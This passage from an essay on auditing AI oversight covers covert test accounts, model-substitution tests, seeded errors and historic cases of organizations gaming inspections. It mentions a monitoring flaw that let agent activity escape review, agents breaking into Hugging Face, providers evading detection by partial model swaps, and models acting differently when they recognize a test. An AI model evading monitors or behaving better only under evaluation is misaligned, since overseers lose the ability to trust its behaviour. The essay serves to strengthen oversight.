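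The EU's maximum fine is much larger. For a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover, it would be 3%, or $300 million, and the same calculation gives an expected fine of almost $6 million a week. Even a small chance of a fine that large would justify paying for the team, provided the developer believed the Commission would impose it.

The main penalty in a voluntary assessment is bad publicity, so a company that can remove an embarrassing finding from the public report has much less to fear from a visit, even an unannounced one. An unannounced assessment with secret results would be much like the Danish trial. Evaluators who can negotiate only one improvement should therefore usually ask for the right to publish rather than the right to visit unannounced.

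### What a company can stage at short notice

Surprise inspections are most valuable for checking practices that a company can improve quickly and temporarily. With a week's notice, a developer could move engineers onto the team that reviews alerts to clear the backlog, and an insurer could tell its doctors to open every file before they sign a rejection. An inspector who watched either team at work would get a good impression but learn almost nothing about what it does the rest of the year.

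Many of these practices leave records that are much harder to produce in a week.

| Claimed practice | What a company could do with a week's notice | Record of what it normally does |
|---|---|---|
| Staff review the monitor's alerts | Add reviewers and clear the backlog | When each past alert arrived, who opened it and what they did next |
| A person reviews each adverse decision | Tell reviewers to slow down | How long they spent on each earlier case |
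| Safety filters run wherever the model does | Switch the filters on everywhere | Daily filter logs, compared with records of computing use |
| Managers follow the release procedure | Write a tidy account of past decisions | Dated drafts and messages from before each release |
| Training has made the model refuse dangerous requests | Little, unless it shows the inspector a different model | The saved version of the model that customers used |

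Good records can make a scheduled inspection as effective as a surprise one. In the earlier example, one organization saves 1 a week by neglecting the rule and the other saves 3. If an inspector comes on a known date but can read logs for the whole year, and any neglect in them leads to a single penalty of 100, the first organization complies, because a year of neglect would save it only 52. The second would save 156, so it accepts the penalty. Random visits without logs had the same effect. If the penalty were 100 for each week of neglect, both organizations would comply all year, even though they knew the date.

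For example, Cigna's doctors could have spent ten minutes on each claim while an inspector watched, but the previous two months of records would still have shown an average of 1.2 seconds per claim unless someone had rewritten them.

An AI company could use its own models to write plausible notes on thousands of old alerts overnight. Automatic timestamps are therefore better evidence than notes, especially if reviewers can't edit the timestamps. The company must also keep the logs for at least as long as the gap between inspections. The inspector needs an independent way to know which logs should exist, because some may be missing, as happened with Anthropic's contractor platforms.

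A surprise inspection adds little when the company doesn't know about the problem. During its visit to Anthropic, METR found that someone could change a single setting and relabel an agent's activity so that the monitoring system skipped it. Anthropic didn't know about this flaw, so advance notice wouldn't have helped the company hide it. Notice may even lead a company to search its own systems before an audit and fix a gap it would otherwise have missed. The auditor then sees somewhat better oversight than the company had in the past, but the system is safer.

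### The cost of turning up unannounced

Charnock and colleagues point out that unannounced visits to an AI developer would be hard to arrange. The company may need time to vet the evaluators, prepare secure laptops, find staff for interviews and decide who will supervise the visit. It might also have to pause or change a large training run.

Most of this work doesn't require the company to know the date. The company could vet a pool of evaluators in advance and keep their laptops and accounts ready. The evaluators could start with records and existing systems, and interview busy staff a few days later. Nuclear, drug and food inspectors already make unannounced visits, although they don't usually need access to an unreleased AI model.

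Unannounced visits still require the company's consent unless a law requires developers to admit inspectors. These visits are most useful at companies that would fix or hide problems if they had notice, and those companies have the most reason to refuse. Without such a law, outsiders can make unannounced checks only on what they can access without permission, which for AI means the products that anyone can use.

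## The view that outsiders should test without asking permission

In a *test purchase*, a tester poses as an ordinary customer or user and records what happens. For example, officials send teenagers into shops to try to buy cigarettes, and campaigners open chatbot accounts with a 13-year-old's date of birth. Because the organization doesn't know it is being tested, it can't choose the tester, cut passages from the report or end the test. Testers also don't need to wait for a new law or a signed agreement.

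A test purchase also shows what customers get. A tester can have the conversation a teenager would have, while an auditor who reads the company's procedure for protecting teenagers still has to guess how it would go. And a company can't prepare for a tester it doesn't recognize. Restaurant staff can tidy up within minutes when a food inspector appears next door, but if any customer might be a tester, they have to treat every customer properly to be safe.

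### How to run a test purchase

The tester starts from a specific claim, such as a promise to alert parents when a teenager seems to be in danger, and writes a script that sets out what to say, in what order, and when to stop. Without a script, the tester could keep pushing until something goes wrong, and nobody could compare the result with a test of another company.

Matched testers differ in only one respect. Researchers who look for discrimination by landlords send pairs of applicants with similar incomes but of different races to ask about the same flat. To test a chatbot, researchers could send the same messages from two accounts, one belonging to a 13-year-old and the other to an adult. If the answers are equally bad, the protections for teenagers did not improve the answers to those messages.

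The tester chooses the days and hours of the tests at random, because a review team may be short of staff at weekends and a developer can change a model overnight.

Testers should write the scoring rules before the first test. "Harmful" is too vague a criterion, but two people could probably agree on whether an answer explained how to hide an eating disorder from a parent. They should score each answer independently, without knowing which company or account it came from, and publish how often they agreed.

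Finally, the tester keeps the full conversation, the time of each message and the account's settings, and lets the organization examine them before publication. The organization may be able to show that the tester made a mistake, or that an alert was sent but went to a spam folder. A tester who plans to repeat the test should withhold some of the scripts, because the organization could otherwise fix only its responses to the scripts it has seen.

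### Shops, clinics and airports

Since the 1990s, American states have had to test a random sample of shops each year to see whether they sell tobacco to minors. A state can lose federal money if more than 20% of its shops do. The national average share of shops that sold to minors fell from about 40% in 1997 to under 10% in 2011. Tougher penalties and changing attitudes to smoking probably explain part of this fall. Many programmes forbid the teenagers who test the shops to lie about their age, so the measured rate is lower than the one a determined teenager would face.

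The effect of a test can wear off quickly. Wagenaar, Toomey and Erickson studied police checks on alcohol sales in American cities and reported in 2005 that a check immediately made a business 17% less likely to sell to someone who looked underage. Within three months, the effect had disappeared in shops and roughly halved in bars and restaurants.

Researchers have used actors to compare what doctors know with what they do. An actor visits a doctor and describes a cough and fever that have lasted two or three weeks, which should make the doctor suspect tuberculosis. Later, as *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* explains, a survey team presents the same case to the same doctor openly, as an exercise. A correct response in either setting is to order a chest X-ray or a sputum test, or to refer the patient.

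*Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* reports that village and township doctors handled 81% of the exercises correctly but treated only about 36% of the disguised actors correctly, a gap of 45 percentage points (95% confidence interval 37 to 53). *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* compares only the use of X-rays and sputum tests and reports a gap of 47 points in China and 62 in Delhi. The doctors in rural China also gave the actors more unnecessary medicines than they had said they would prescribe.

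Lack of training can't explain these gaps, because the same doctors knew the right answer. Like the exercise, much of the evidence about AI oversight doesn't show what happens in practice. A developer's published test scores show how a model performs in a test, and a deployer's training records show what its reviewers know. A regulator that relied on either could be as wrong as a health ministry that judged clinics by their doctors' scores on written exams.

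Covert tests can also expose failures in organizations that already inspect themselves heavily. In 2015, undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock weapons and explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The investigators knew the system's weaknesses, so an ordinary smuggler would probably have succeeded less often. The public learned of the result only through a leak, a drawback of leaving covert tests entirely to governments.

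### Test accounts posing as children

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 and promised, among other protections, to notify parents about dangerous conversations. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, had already spent weeks testing ChatGPT on accounts registered to teenagers. It repeated many of the tests after the launch and sent more than 4,000 prompts in all. Fowler (2026) describes the tests in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*.

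One tester pretended to be 13, opened an account linked to a parent's, and spent 15 minutes talking about harming herself. Others continued for up to an hour. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, reports that no parent received an alert from any of the more than a dozen new accounts. Four alerts did arrive in the wider testing, all from accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations.

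Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay, and after the launch it more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But among answers that clinical reviewers thought should mention a crisis service, the share that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%.

The testers also checked whether OpenAI's software would detect teenagers who had signed up as adults. Over a week they sent roughly 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies mentioned that age, discussing how people differ "at 13", but the accounts stayed in adult mode.

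OpenAI objected that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Fowler replied that OpenAI had disclosed the delay of several hours only after the tests, and that alerts had also failed well after that. The objection doesn't rescue the alerts, but it does identify a weakness in test accounts. They are usually new, and most real customers' accounts aren't. Testers should open accounts weeks in advance and use them normally, which costs time but little money. (Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates, and evidently criticized OpenAI anyway.)

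The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, found similar problems in November. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave harmful answers to simulated children in 41% of cases, and in 82% when testers used simple tricks to bypass the safeguards. Parents almost never received an alert. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that alerts also varied across the four countries in the test, so parents can't assume a safeguard that works in one country will work in another.

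The 41% figure is for a child who asks directly, and the 82% figure is for a child who is trying to get around the rules. The testers chose risky subjects, so neither figure measures how often real children's conversations go wrong. Only OpenAI's own records could show how often children raise those subjects.

Test accounts also let outsiders compare companies. In March 2026 the CCDH and CNN posed as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland and asked ten chatbots for help planning violent attacks. Eight helped, and Perplexity and Meta AI did so almost every time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Such comparisons are hard to get from evaluators who work inside companies. METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons in its report on four developers.

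### Advertisements that should never run

Social media platforms promise to review advertisements, mostly with automated systems, before publishing them. Testers can check this by submitting advertisements that plainly break the rules. In February 2025, just before Germany's federal election, the campaign group Eko submitted advertisements containing hate speech against Muslims and Jews, some illustrated with AI-generated pictures of burning mosques and synagogues. X approved all ten and Meta approved five, according to Kowatek's *Meta, X approved ads containing violent anti-Muslim, antisemitic hate speech*.

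Global Witness, another campaign group, had run a similar test in Ireland before the European elections of 2024. It submitted 16 advertisements containing election disinformation to TikTok, YouTube and X, and withdrew them after review, before anyone could see them. TikTok approved all 16 and YouTube approved two. X stopped all of them and suspended the account.

X therefore had a perfect score in Ireland and the worst possible score in Germany less than a year later. The advertisements were different, so this doesn't prove that X's review got worse, but it is a good reason not to rely on one test. YouTube's results also varied between countries. Global Witness found that it caught the disinformation in a British test but approved all of it in India. A platform that reviews advertisements carefully only where a regulator is watching would produce this pattern, but so could differences in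 language or staffing.

### Why testers must use the customer's route

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned a much larger test. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that the researchers collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races from seven chatbots and search tools. They took the questions word for word from Google's most common search suggestions, so it is hard to accuse them of tricking the chatbots.

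In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was wrong or out of date in a third of its answers, Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth. The chatbots also failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

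McQue (2026) reported the results and Anthropic's objection to them for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The researchers had sent some of their questions through Anthropic's API, the interface other companies' software uses to send requests directly to the model. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there.

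The objection is plausible. Anthropic and Meta told Proof News in 2024 that they did not carry their chatbots' election safeguards over to their APIs. A chatbot on a company's own website combines a model with instructions, filters and often a web search. A tester who uses the API may be testing the model without them. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes the company's efforts to direct people to accurate voting information. A wrong answer from a product without those safeguards can't show that they failed.

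IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through both routes and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). If so, the finding holds, but the comparison was internal. Publishing it would have let Anthropic and everyone else check it. The API results would matter even if the routes differed, because many businesses build products on the API and their customers may not get the safeguards either.

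The CCDH's 2025 research had the same weakness. *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* describes three accounts that the group created for imaginary 13-year-olds. But according to CommBox's *Fake friend*, the CCDH's headline figure, that 53% of answers were harmful, came from 1,200 answers it obtained through the API. The API made it easy to ask the same questions many times, but few 13-year-olds use it. Testers who need a large sample could use the API for most of it, put a few hundred randomly chosen questions through the ordinary website or app as well, and publish the difference between the results.

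NPR also ran its own small test, in which reporters posed as three New York voters with different politics. All five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. When the reporters wrote that they were in a hurry, four of the five gave lists to the liberal and conservative voters. OpenAI objected that an experiment designed to draw out a particular response did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic had found that people asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude. Both points concern how often the problem arises, and neither shows that the safeguard works when someone needs it.

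### Is it the model the provider advertises?

A customer can also receive the wrong model. Many companies sell access to the same openly available models, and a provider can save money by secretly serving a smaller one or by quantizing the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely. The answers may still look competent, so a customer can't tell whether this has happened by reading a few of them.

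A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it will give different answers to the same question, but over many attempts some answers will be more common than others. A statistical test can help by comparing these patterns. The tester sends the same prompts repeatedly to the provider and to a trustworthy copy of the model, then checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source.

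Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. It starts from a score, k, for how similar two pieces of text are. If x and x′ are answers from the provider and y and y′ are answers from the trusted copy, then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If the two sources are the same, answers from one resemble the other's answers as closely as they resemble each other, and the total is about zero. If the sources differ, answers from the same source resemble each other more closely, and the total rises. To check whether chance could explain the total, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random piles, recalculates the total and repeats this many times. A real total larger than 95% of the shuffled ones is good evidence of a difference.

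The test detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time, using an average of ten answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the model Meta had released. Some providers may have had legitimate reasons, such as adding a hidden watermark to the text, but a customer would reasonably want to know about the change.

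Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the test rarely detected when a provider had quantized one of the smaller models. A provider could also defeat it by swapping the model on a random share of requests. When 20% were swapped, the test did no better than chance. It could also raise false alarms, because two honest providers may run the same model on different software and get noticeably different answers.

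Researchers have since made progress on each problem. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that a provider can't pick out the tester's requests and send them to the right model. For each prompt, the tester gets one answer from the provider and many from the trusted copy, then ranks them all by a numerical score. If the models are the same, the provider's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. *API-TAIL* (2026) adjusts for legitimate differences in how providers run a model, then counts the answers that remain highly unusual. It passed its false-alarm check on all 26 honest services tested and could detect 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, costing only cents.

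These methods require a trustworthy copy of the model, and outsiders don't have one for Claude or ChatGPT. They can detect changes by comparing this month's answers with last month's, but they can't tell whether either set came from the model that the developer's safety report describes. An auditor with inside access could record a large set of reference answers during the audit for outsiders to compare against later.

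A developer may also switch models openly, but only for certain requests. In 2026, independent testers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found that it refused some of their prompts and passed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic had also written in the model's safety documentation that it would silently degrade Fable's behaviour if a classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier AI, which Anthropic's terms forbade. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that developers should therefore give guarantees about the answers they serve as well as how they train their models. A substitution test of everyday questions would not have detected the switching or the degradation.

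### Proof of which model answered

A mathematical proof could replace the statistics. In November 2026 Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026).

The provider publishes the commitment to the model's weights once, and afterwards can't produce a valid proof for a reply from different weights. The proof reveals nothing about the weights, so the method could work for secret models, of which outsiders have no trusted copy. If an evaluator tested a model with a particular commitment, customers could check that their replies came from the same model. The report of the *AViD Workshop 2026* calls this use promising, because an evaluator's results may no longer be valid once the developer modifies the model.

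The main obstacle is the amount of computing that proofs require. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that running a large Llama model with proofs took about 72 times as much computing as running it without them, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) takes up about 19 megabytes, and a customer's computer needs about 20 seconds to check it. If providers could prove replies after sending them, customers might demand proof for a random one in a thousand, which would add only about 7% to 9% to the computing required. A provider that swapped models for a tenth of its replies would then have about a 96% chance of being caught within 30 demands for proof.

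Anthropic also warns that its paper, its formally checked protocol and the running code may not match exactly, and people still have to compare them. Unlike a test purchase, this method needs the provider's cooperation. It wouldn't show whether a filter outside the model was running or whether a person had reviewed the reply.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a deployer claims that a person reviews every complaint about its AI system within a day. The tester sends complaints at random times and counts how many go unanswered after 24 hours. If the deployer misses 5% of complaints, the chance that 60 test complaints are all answered in time is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. So sending 60 complaints gives the tester about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

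Even if all 60 get an answer in time, the tester can't conclude that the claim is true, because a failure rate of almost 5% would produce the same result about one time in twenty.

| Test complaints | Chance of at least one failure if the deployer misses 1% | Chance if it misses 5% | Highest miss rate still plausible after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 14% |
| 60 | 45% | 95% | 4.9% |
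| 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% | 1.0% |

The last column is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so ruling out a rate five times lower takes five times as many tests. But a single failure is enough to disprove a claim that uses the word "every". The tester needs a larger sample to estimate the miss rate. Three failures in 60 tests would suggest a rate of 5%, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from 1% to 14%.

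The calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample. If the deployer misses complaints only at weekends, 60 test complaints sent on Tuesdays won't reveal the problem, however many it misses then. Staff at a small business that normally gets ten complaints a week may also notice if 60 arrive at once, so the tester may have to spread them over months.

A reply within a day also doesn't prove that a person read the complaint, since another AI system could have written it.

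### Planting errors for reviewers to find

*Seeded cases* are artificial cases with known right answers, placed among real ones to see whether reviewers catch them. Airports have used them for decades. The X-ray machine inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener should press a button to report it. The machine then reveals that the threat was artificial and records whether the screener noticed it. Real bombs are so rare that, without these tests, airports could go years without learning which screeners would miss one.

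An auditor could do the same at an insurer where doctors approve an AI system's decisions, by adding 50 cases in which the system's recommendation is clearly wrong. If the doctors catch 30, their catch rate for such errors is about 60%, with a plausible range of 45% to 74%. The auditor can also estimate how many real errors the doctors missed. If they caught 120 over the same period, and real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were about 200 in total and they missed about 80. Doctors who sign batches without opening the files, as Cigna's did, would catch almost none of the 50 planted errors.

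Outsiders can run a weaker version of this test without permission. For example, they could send a complaint with a routine covering letter and an attached receipt that settles the matter in the customer's favour. A rejection would suggest that nobody opened the attachment. A correct answer would be less informative, because it could come from software that read the receipt.

Planted errors also change how people work. In an experiment published in 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search pictures for particular objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reviewers of a fairly accurate AI system also see mostly correct decisions, so they may stop looking hard. An auditor who adds many errors for a week will find reviewers more alert than usual. Adding a few errors all the time,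 as airports do, gives a fairer measurement and probably keeps reviewers more alert.

The organization must change the planted cases often enough that staff don't learn to recognize them. Someone outside the review team also needs a list of these cases, so they can stop bills from being sent to fictional patients.

### What outsiders can't reach

Testers who pose as customers learn nothing about how an organization uses AI internally. They would have missed both the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and the gap in Anthropic's filters on its contractor platforms.

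Outsiders also struggle to tell from a bad result which safeguard failed. When no alert reached a parent, the software may have missed the danger, a human reviewer may have dismissed the warning, or the account may not have been properly linked. Engineers need logs to find out which of these happened before they can fix the problem. Good results are ambiguous too, since a model may refuse a dangerous request because of its training while the filter that should have blocked the request is switched off.

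Some claims are too dangerous to test this way. A tester who got a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon would then possess the instructions. Government laboratories and vetted specialists are better placed to run those tests.

### Should the law protect testers?

Terms of service commonly forbid users to give false details or get around safeguards, and many test purchases require one or the other. A company that objects can close the tester's accounts or sue. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research into hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that the suit was about punishing the group for its speech, but a small research team might not have been able to afford eight months of legal fees.

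Testers in the United States probably have less reason to fear prosecution. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers planned to create fake accounts on hiring websites to look for discrimination. A federal court ruled that breaking a website's terms in this way would not violate the main federal law against hacking. The ruling doesn't stop a company from closing accounts or suing for breach of contract.

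*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and not to suspend their accounts. Many companies already offer similar protection to researchers who look for security holes in their software. But a law would protect testers better, because a company could withdraw a voluntary promise after an embarrassing report.

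Companies can reasonably object that criminals would pose as researchers, and a filter can't identify the motive of someone who asks a chatbot for help with an attack. The law could address this by protecting testers based on how they act instead of their job titles. To qualify, they would have to keep records, avoid other people's data, report dangerous flaws privately before publishing them, and do no more than the test requires. The filter could still block their requests, because testers need protection from lawsuits but don't need the chatbot to answer.

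If researchers had to register in advance, they would be easier to distinguish from criminals, but the company would also know whom to treat well. A university or regulator could instead hold the names and test plans under seal and reveal them only if the company complained.

Testing by competitors raises another difficulty. Ticong (2026) reports in *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* that Meta's contractors used fake teenage accounts to test ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI on high-risk prompts. Rivals have the money and the motive to find real failures, but they might also use protected access to copy a product, or publish only the results that make their own products look better. Lawmakers could limit protection to testers who publish their methods and full results and don't use the answers to train a competing model.

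Tests can also harm bystanders. A tester posing as a suicidal teenager may take up the time of a reviewer who should be helping a real one, and a false advertisement may reach voters if the tester withdraws it too late. Testers can reduce these risks by keeping samples small and ending a test as soon as a person steps in. For the most sensitive claims, a regulator could run the tests itself, as American states do with test purchases of tobacco, and publish each company's results.

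## How organizations game checks, and how the gaming is found

Test purchases work because the organization can't tell the tester from a customer. Most other checks are easier to game. An organization may behave better while an inspector is in the building, recognize the test, find out in advance what the inspector will examine, or hand over something better than customers get. Each tactic has a well-documented case in which someone eventually noticed it.

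### Behaving better while someone is watching

In 2010 an administrator of a Long Island nursing home called the annual inspection "our Super Bowl" and said staffing would drop once it was over. To find out how common this was, researchers needed staffing figures for days without an inspection. Oklahoma had them because it requires nursing homes to report staffing for every shift to show that they meet a state minimum.

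Huang and Hirth (2015), in *Gaming of Quality Inspection*, matched these reports with 633 inspection dates and found that staffing was 6.3% higher during inspections. It rose as the inspection began, stayed high for about three days and then fell quickly. In about a fifth of the homes the rise averaged 23.6%, but Huang and Hirth chose those homes because their staffing jumped, so that figure partly reflects the selection.

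The homes don't seem to have shifted staff hours from the weeks before and after, when staffing was about normal, or sent patients away to improve the ratio of staff to patients. They probably added shifts or brought in temporary workers. Huang and Hirth think the homes knew the dates in advance, which would mean someone leaked them. But a manager who sees inspectors arrive in the morning can call in extra nurses that day, which would produce much the same staffing figures.

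The paper is an early draft and covers only about half of Oklahoma's nursing homes. National payroll records have since shown the same pattern, a rise in staffing followed by "a return to normal after inspectors leave", in the words of the health economist David Grabowski (Medical Xpress, *New data resource reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes*, 2019).

American hospitals also do better under inspection, but this is harder to call gaming. Inspectors from the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, arrive unannounced every 18 to 36 months and stay for about a week. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during those weeks with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. Of the patients admitted during an inspection, 7.03%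 died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22) overall and 0.38 points in major teaching hospitals.

To test whether the drop in deaths could be due to chance, the researchers reran the analysis 1,000 times with random inspection dates. The real drop was larger than 99.5% of the changes in those runs.

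This arguably counts as gaming because the hospitals usually gave worse care than inspectors saw, though they were evidently capable of better. If the 1.46 million patients admitted in the surrounding weeks had received inspection-week care, about 1,750 fewer would have died, although the confidence interval runs from about 150 to 3,200.

On the other hand, nobody faked anything, and the drop in deaths was real. A hospital putting on a show would also be expected to improve the things inspectors look at, but *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (Miller, 2017) reports that researchers found no difference in hospital-acquired infections or preventable pressure ulcers. The researchers suspect that doctors and nurses concentrated harder. AcademyHealth points out that nobody knows how the deaths were prevented, since these other measures didn't change.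 It also notes that the study was observational and the effect small.

Patients in the hospital during an inspection do benefit from the improvement, but someone who uses the inspection to choose a hospital will slightly overestimate its usual quality of care. *Patient mortality drops during inspections*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the Joint Commission responded by urging hospitals to treat every week as if inspectors were there.

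Improvements made before an inspection may be difficult to sustain. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* followed one hospital, whose scores rose before an accreditation visit and dropped immediately afterwards. The trend then worsened on 48% of the measures and improved on 4%, although the hospital kept some of the benefit.

### Recognizing the test

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer must show that the car meets emission limits. The standard test runs the car on laboratory rollers through a published pattern of speeds. In 2006 Volkswagen began designing a diesel engine to meet a stricter limit on nitrogen oxides, but its engineers realized they couldn't do so with an engine that enough customers would want. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they wrote software that recognized the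 published pattern, ran the pollution controls in full during the test, and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

Two sets of official tests missed Volkswagen's defeat-device software for years. Manufacturers had to test cars already on the road, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested a few dozen more each year in its own laboratory. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that neither indicated a problem, and that it took non-standard testing to reveal the software. The EPA had been catching manufacturers with defeat devices since the 1970s, and had accused Volkswagen of using them in 1973.

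The discovery began in Europe, where some diesel cars passed their tests but polluted far more on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, hired West Virginia University to see whether the same was true in America. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) put portable instruments in three cars and drove them around California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide limit, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. In California's official laboratory, the same two cars had emitted about half the limit or less.

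WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two cars that exceeded the emissions limit as Volkswagens. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so compliance was technically possible. One of the Volkswagens also met the limit while cruising on flat highway, so a tester who drove it only there would have found nothing wrong.

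Thompson and colleagues had found an unexplained discrepancy. They accused nobody and warned against generalizing from three cars. For about 18 months, Volkswagen falsely blamed mechanical faults in the data and presentations it gave regulators. It also improved the cheat during this period. Some cars had been breaking down, and engineers thought running in test mode was straining them, so they added a feature that used the angle of the steering wheel to help recognize a test. Volkswagen installed it in customers' cars through an update that it described as a repair.

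Volkswagen confessed in September 2015 after the regulators demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. California then wrote test patterns that differed from the published ones. In a letter to Volkswagen that November, the California Air Resources Board (2015) reported that the new patterns had exposed the same behaviour in two larger models, an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg.

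An AI developer could do something similar by recognizing an evaluator's account, network address or usual test questions and applying stricter filters to the evaluator's requests. A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, even if nobody programmed it to. In either case, the tester should do as California did and vary the test until it looks like ordinary use.

### Learning what the inspector will check

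The accounting firm KPMG gamed its inspections by obtaining the list of audits that inspectors would examine. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors in the United States, inspects a sample of each large firm's audits and keeps its choices secret until it notifies the firm. It found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected in 2013. That rate of 46% was up from 34% a year earlier, and KPMG made lowering it a priority.

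*In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a Securities and Exchange Commission order whose facts KPMG admitted, describes how the firm got confidential information about inspections by its regulator, the PCAOB. In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on the team inspecting it. He brought the confidential list of that year's inspections and the criteria for choosing them. Sweet testified that a senior partner told him to remember where his pay came from. The firm also hired a consultant to predict the following year's inspections, and Sweet passed on what he knew about the PCAOB's methods.

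The 2015 list was of little use because KPMG had already locked the papers for nearly all of the audits. The group got the 2016 list earlier. Auditors at the time had 45 days after issuing a report to finish assembling the papers behind it, and KPMG staff used that time to review and revise the papers for audits they knew the PCAOB would inspect. The inspection results improved substantially.

In February 2017 a PCAOB employee read out about 50 stock ticker symbols, the full list for that year, to a former colleague who now worked at KPMG. The scheme was exposed after Sweet warned one partner that an audit was on the list, not through a comparison of data. JD Supra's *The KPMG Debacle* reports that the information reached KPMG's general counsel and the firm's lawyers began asking questions. Sweet and the former colleague started deleting emails and destroying documents.

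The PCAOB could have caught the scheme sooner by choosing a few extra audits to inspect at the last moment and leaving them off the list. If the listed audits had looked much better than the extra ones, the PCAOB would have known something was wrong. It could also have checked when staff had edited each file, since the late changes would have clustered in the listed audits.

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, and the PCAOB tightened its security. But by March 2024 none of the six criminal convictions still stood. Prosecutors had concluded that a regulator's inspection plans were not the kind of property the wire fraud law protects, as Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024) explains. A law that sets up AI inspectors should therefore make leaking their plans a separate offence.

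The same risk exists in AI, where a small number of experts move between evaluators, governments and developers. An evaluator's private test questions, or its list of systems to sample, would be valuable to the company being checked. A regulator could make inspectors wait before they join a developer, and could draw the sample on the morning of the visit so that no one could steal the list beforehand.

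KPMG's staff also shared answers to mandatory accounting exams, some of which the SEC had ordered after an earlier failure. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) adds that some staff found they could lower the pass mark by changing a number in a web link, and passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct. A deployer that offers training certificates as evidence of careful human review is relying on the same kind of check.

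### A special version for the testers

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. LMArena turns the votes into a score for each model. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it announced that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417, which put it in second place.

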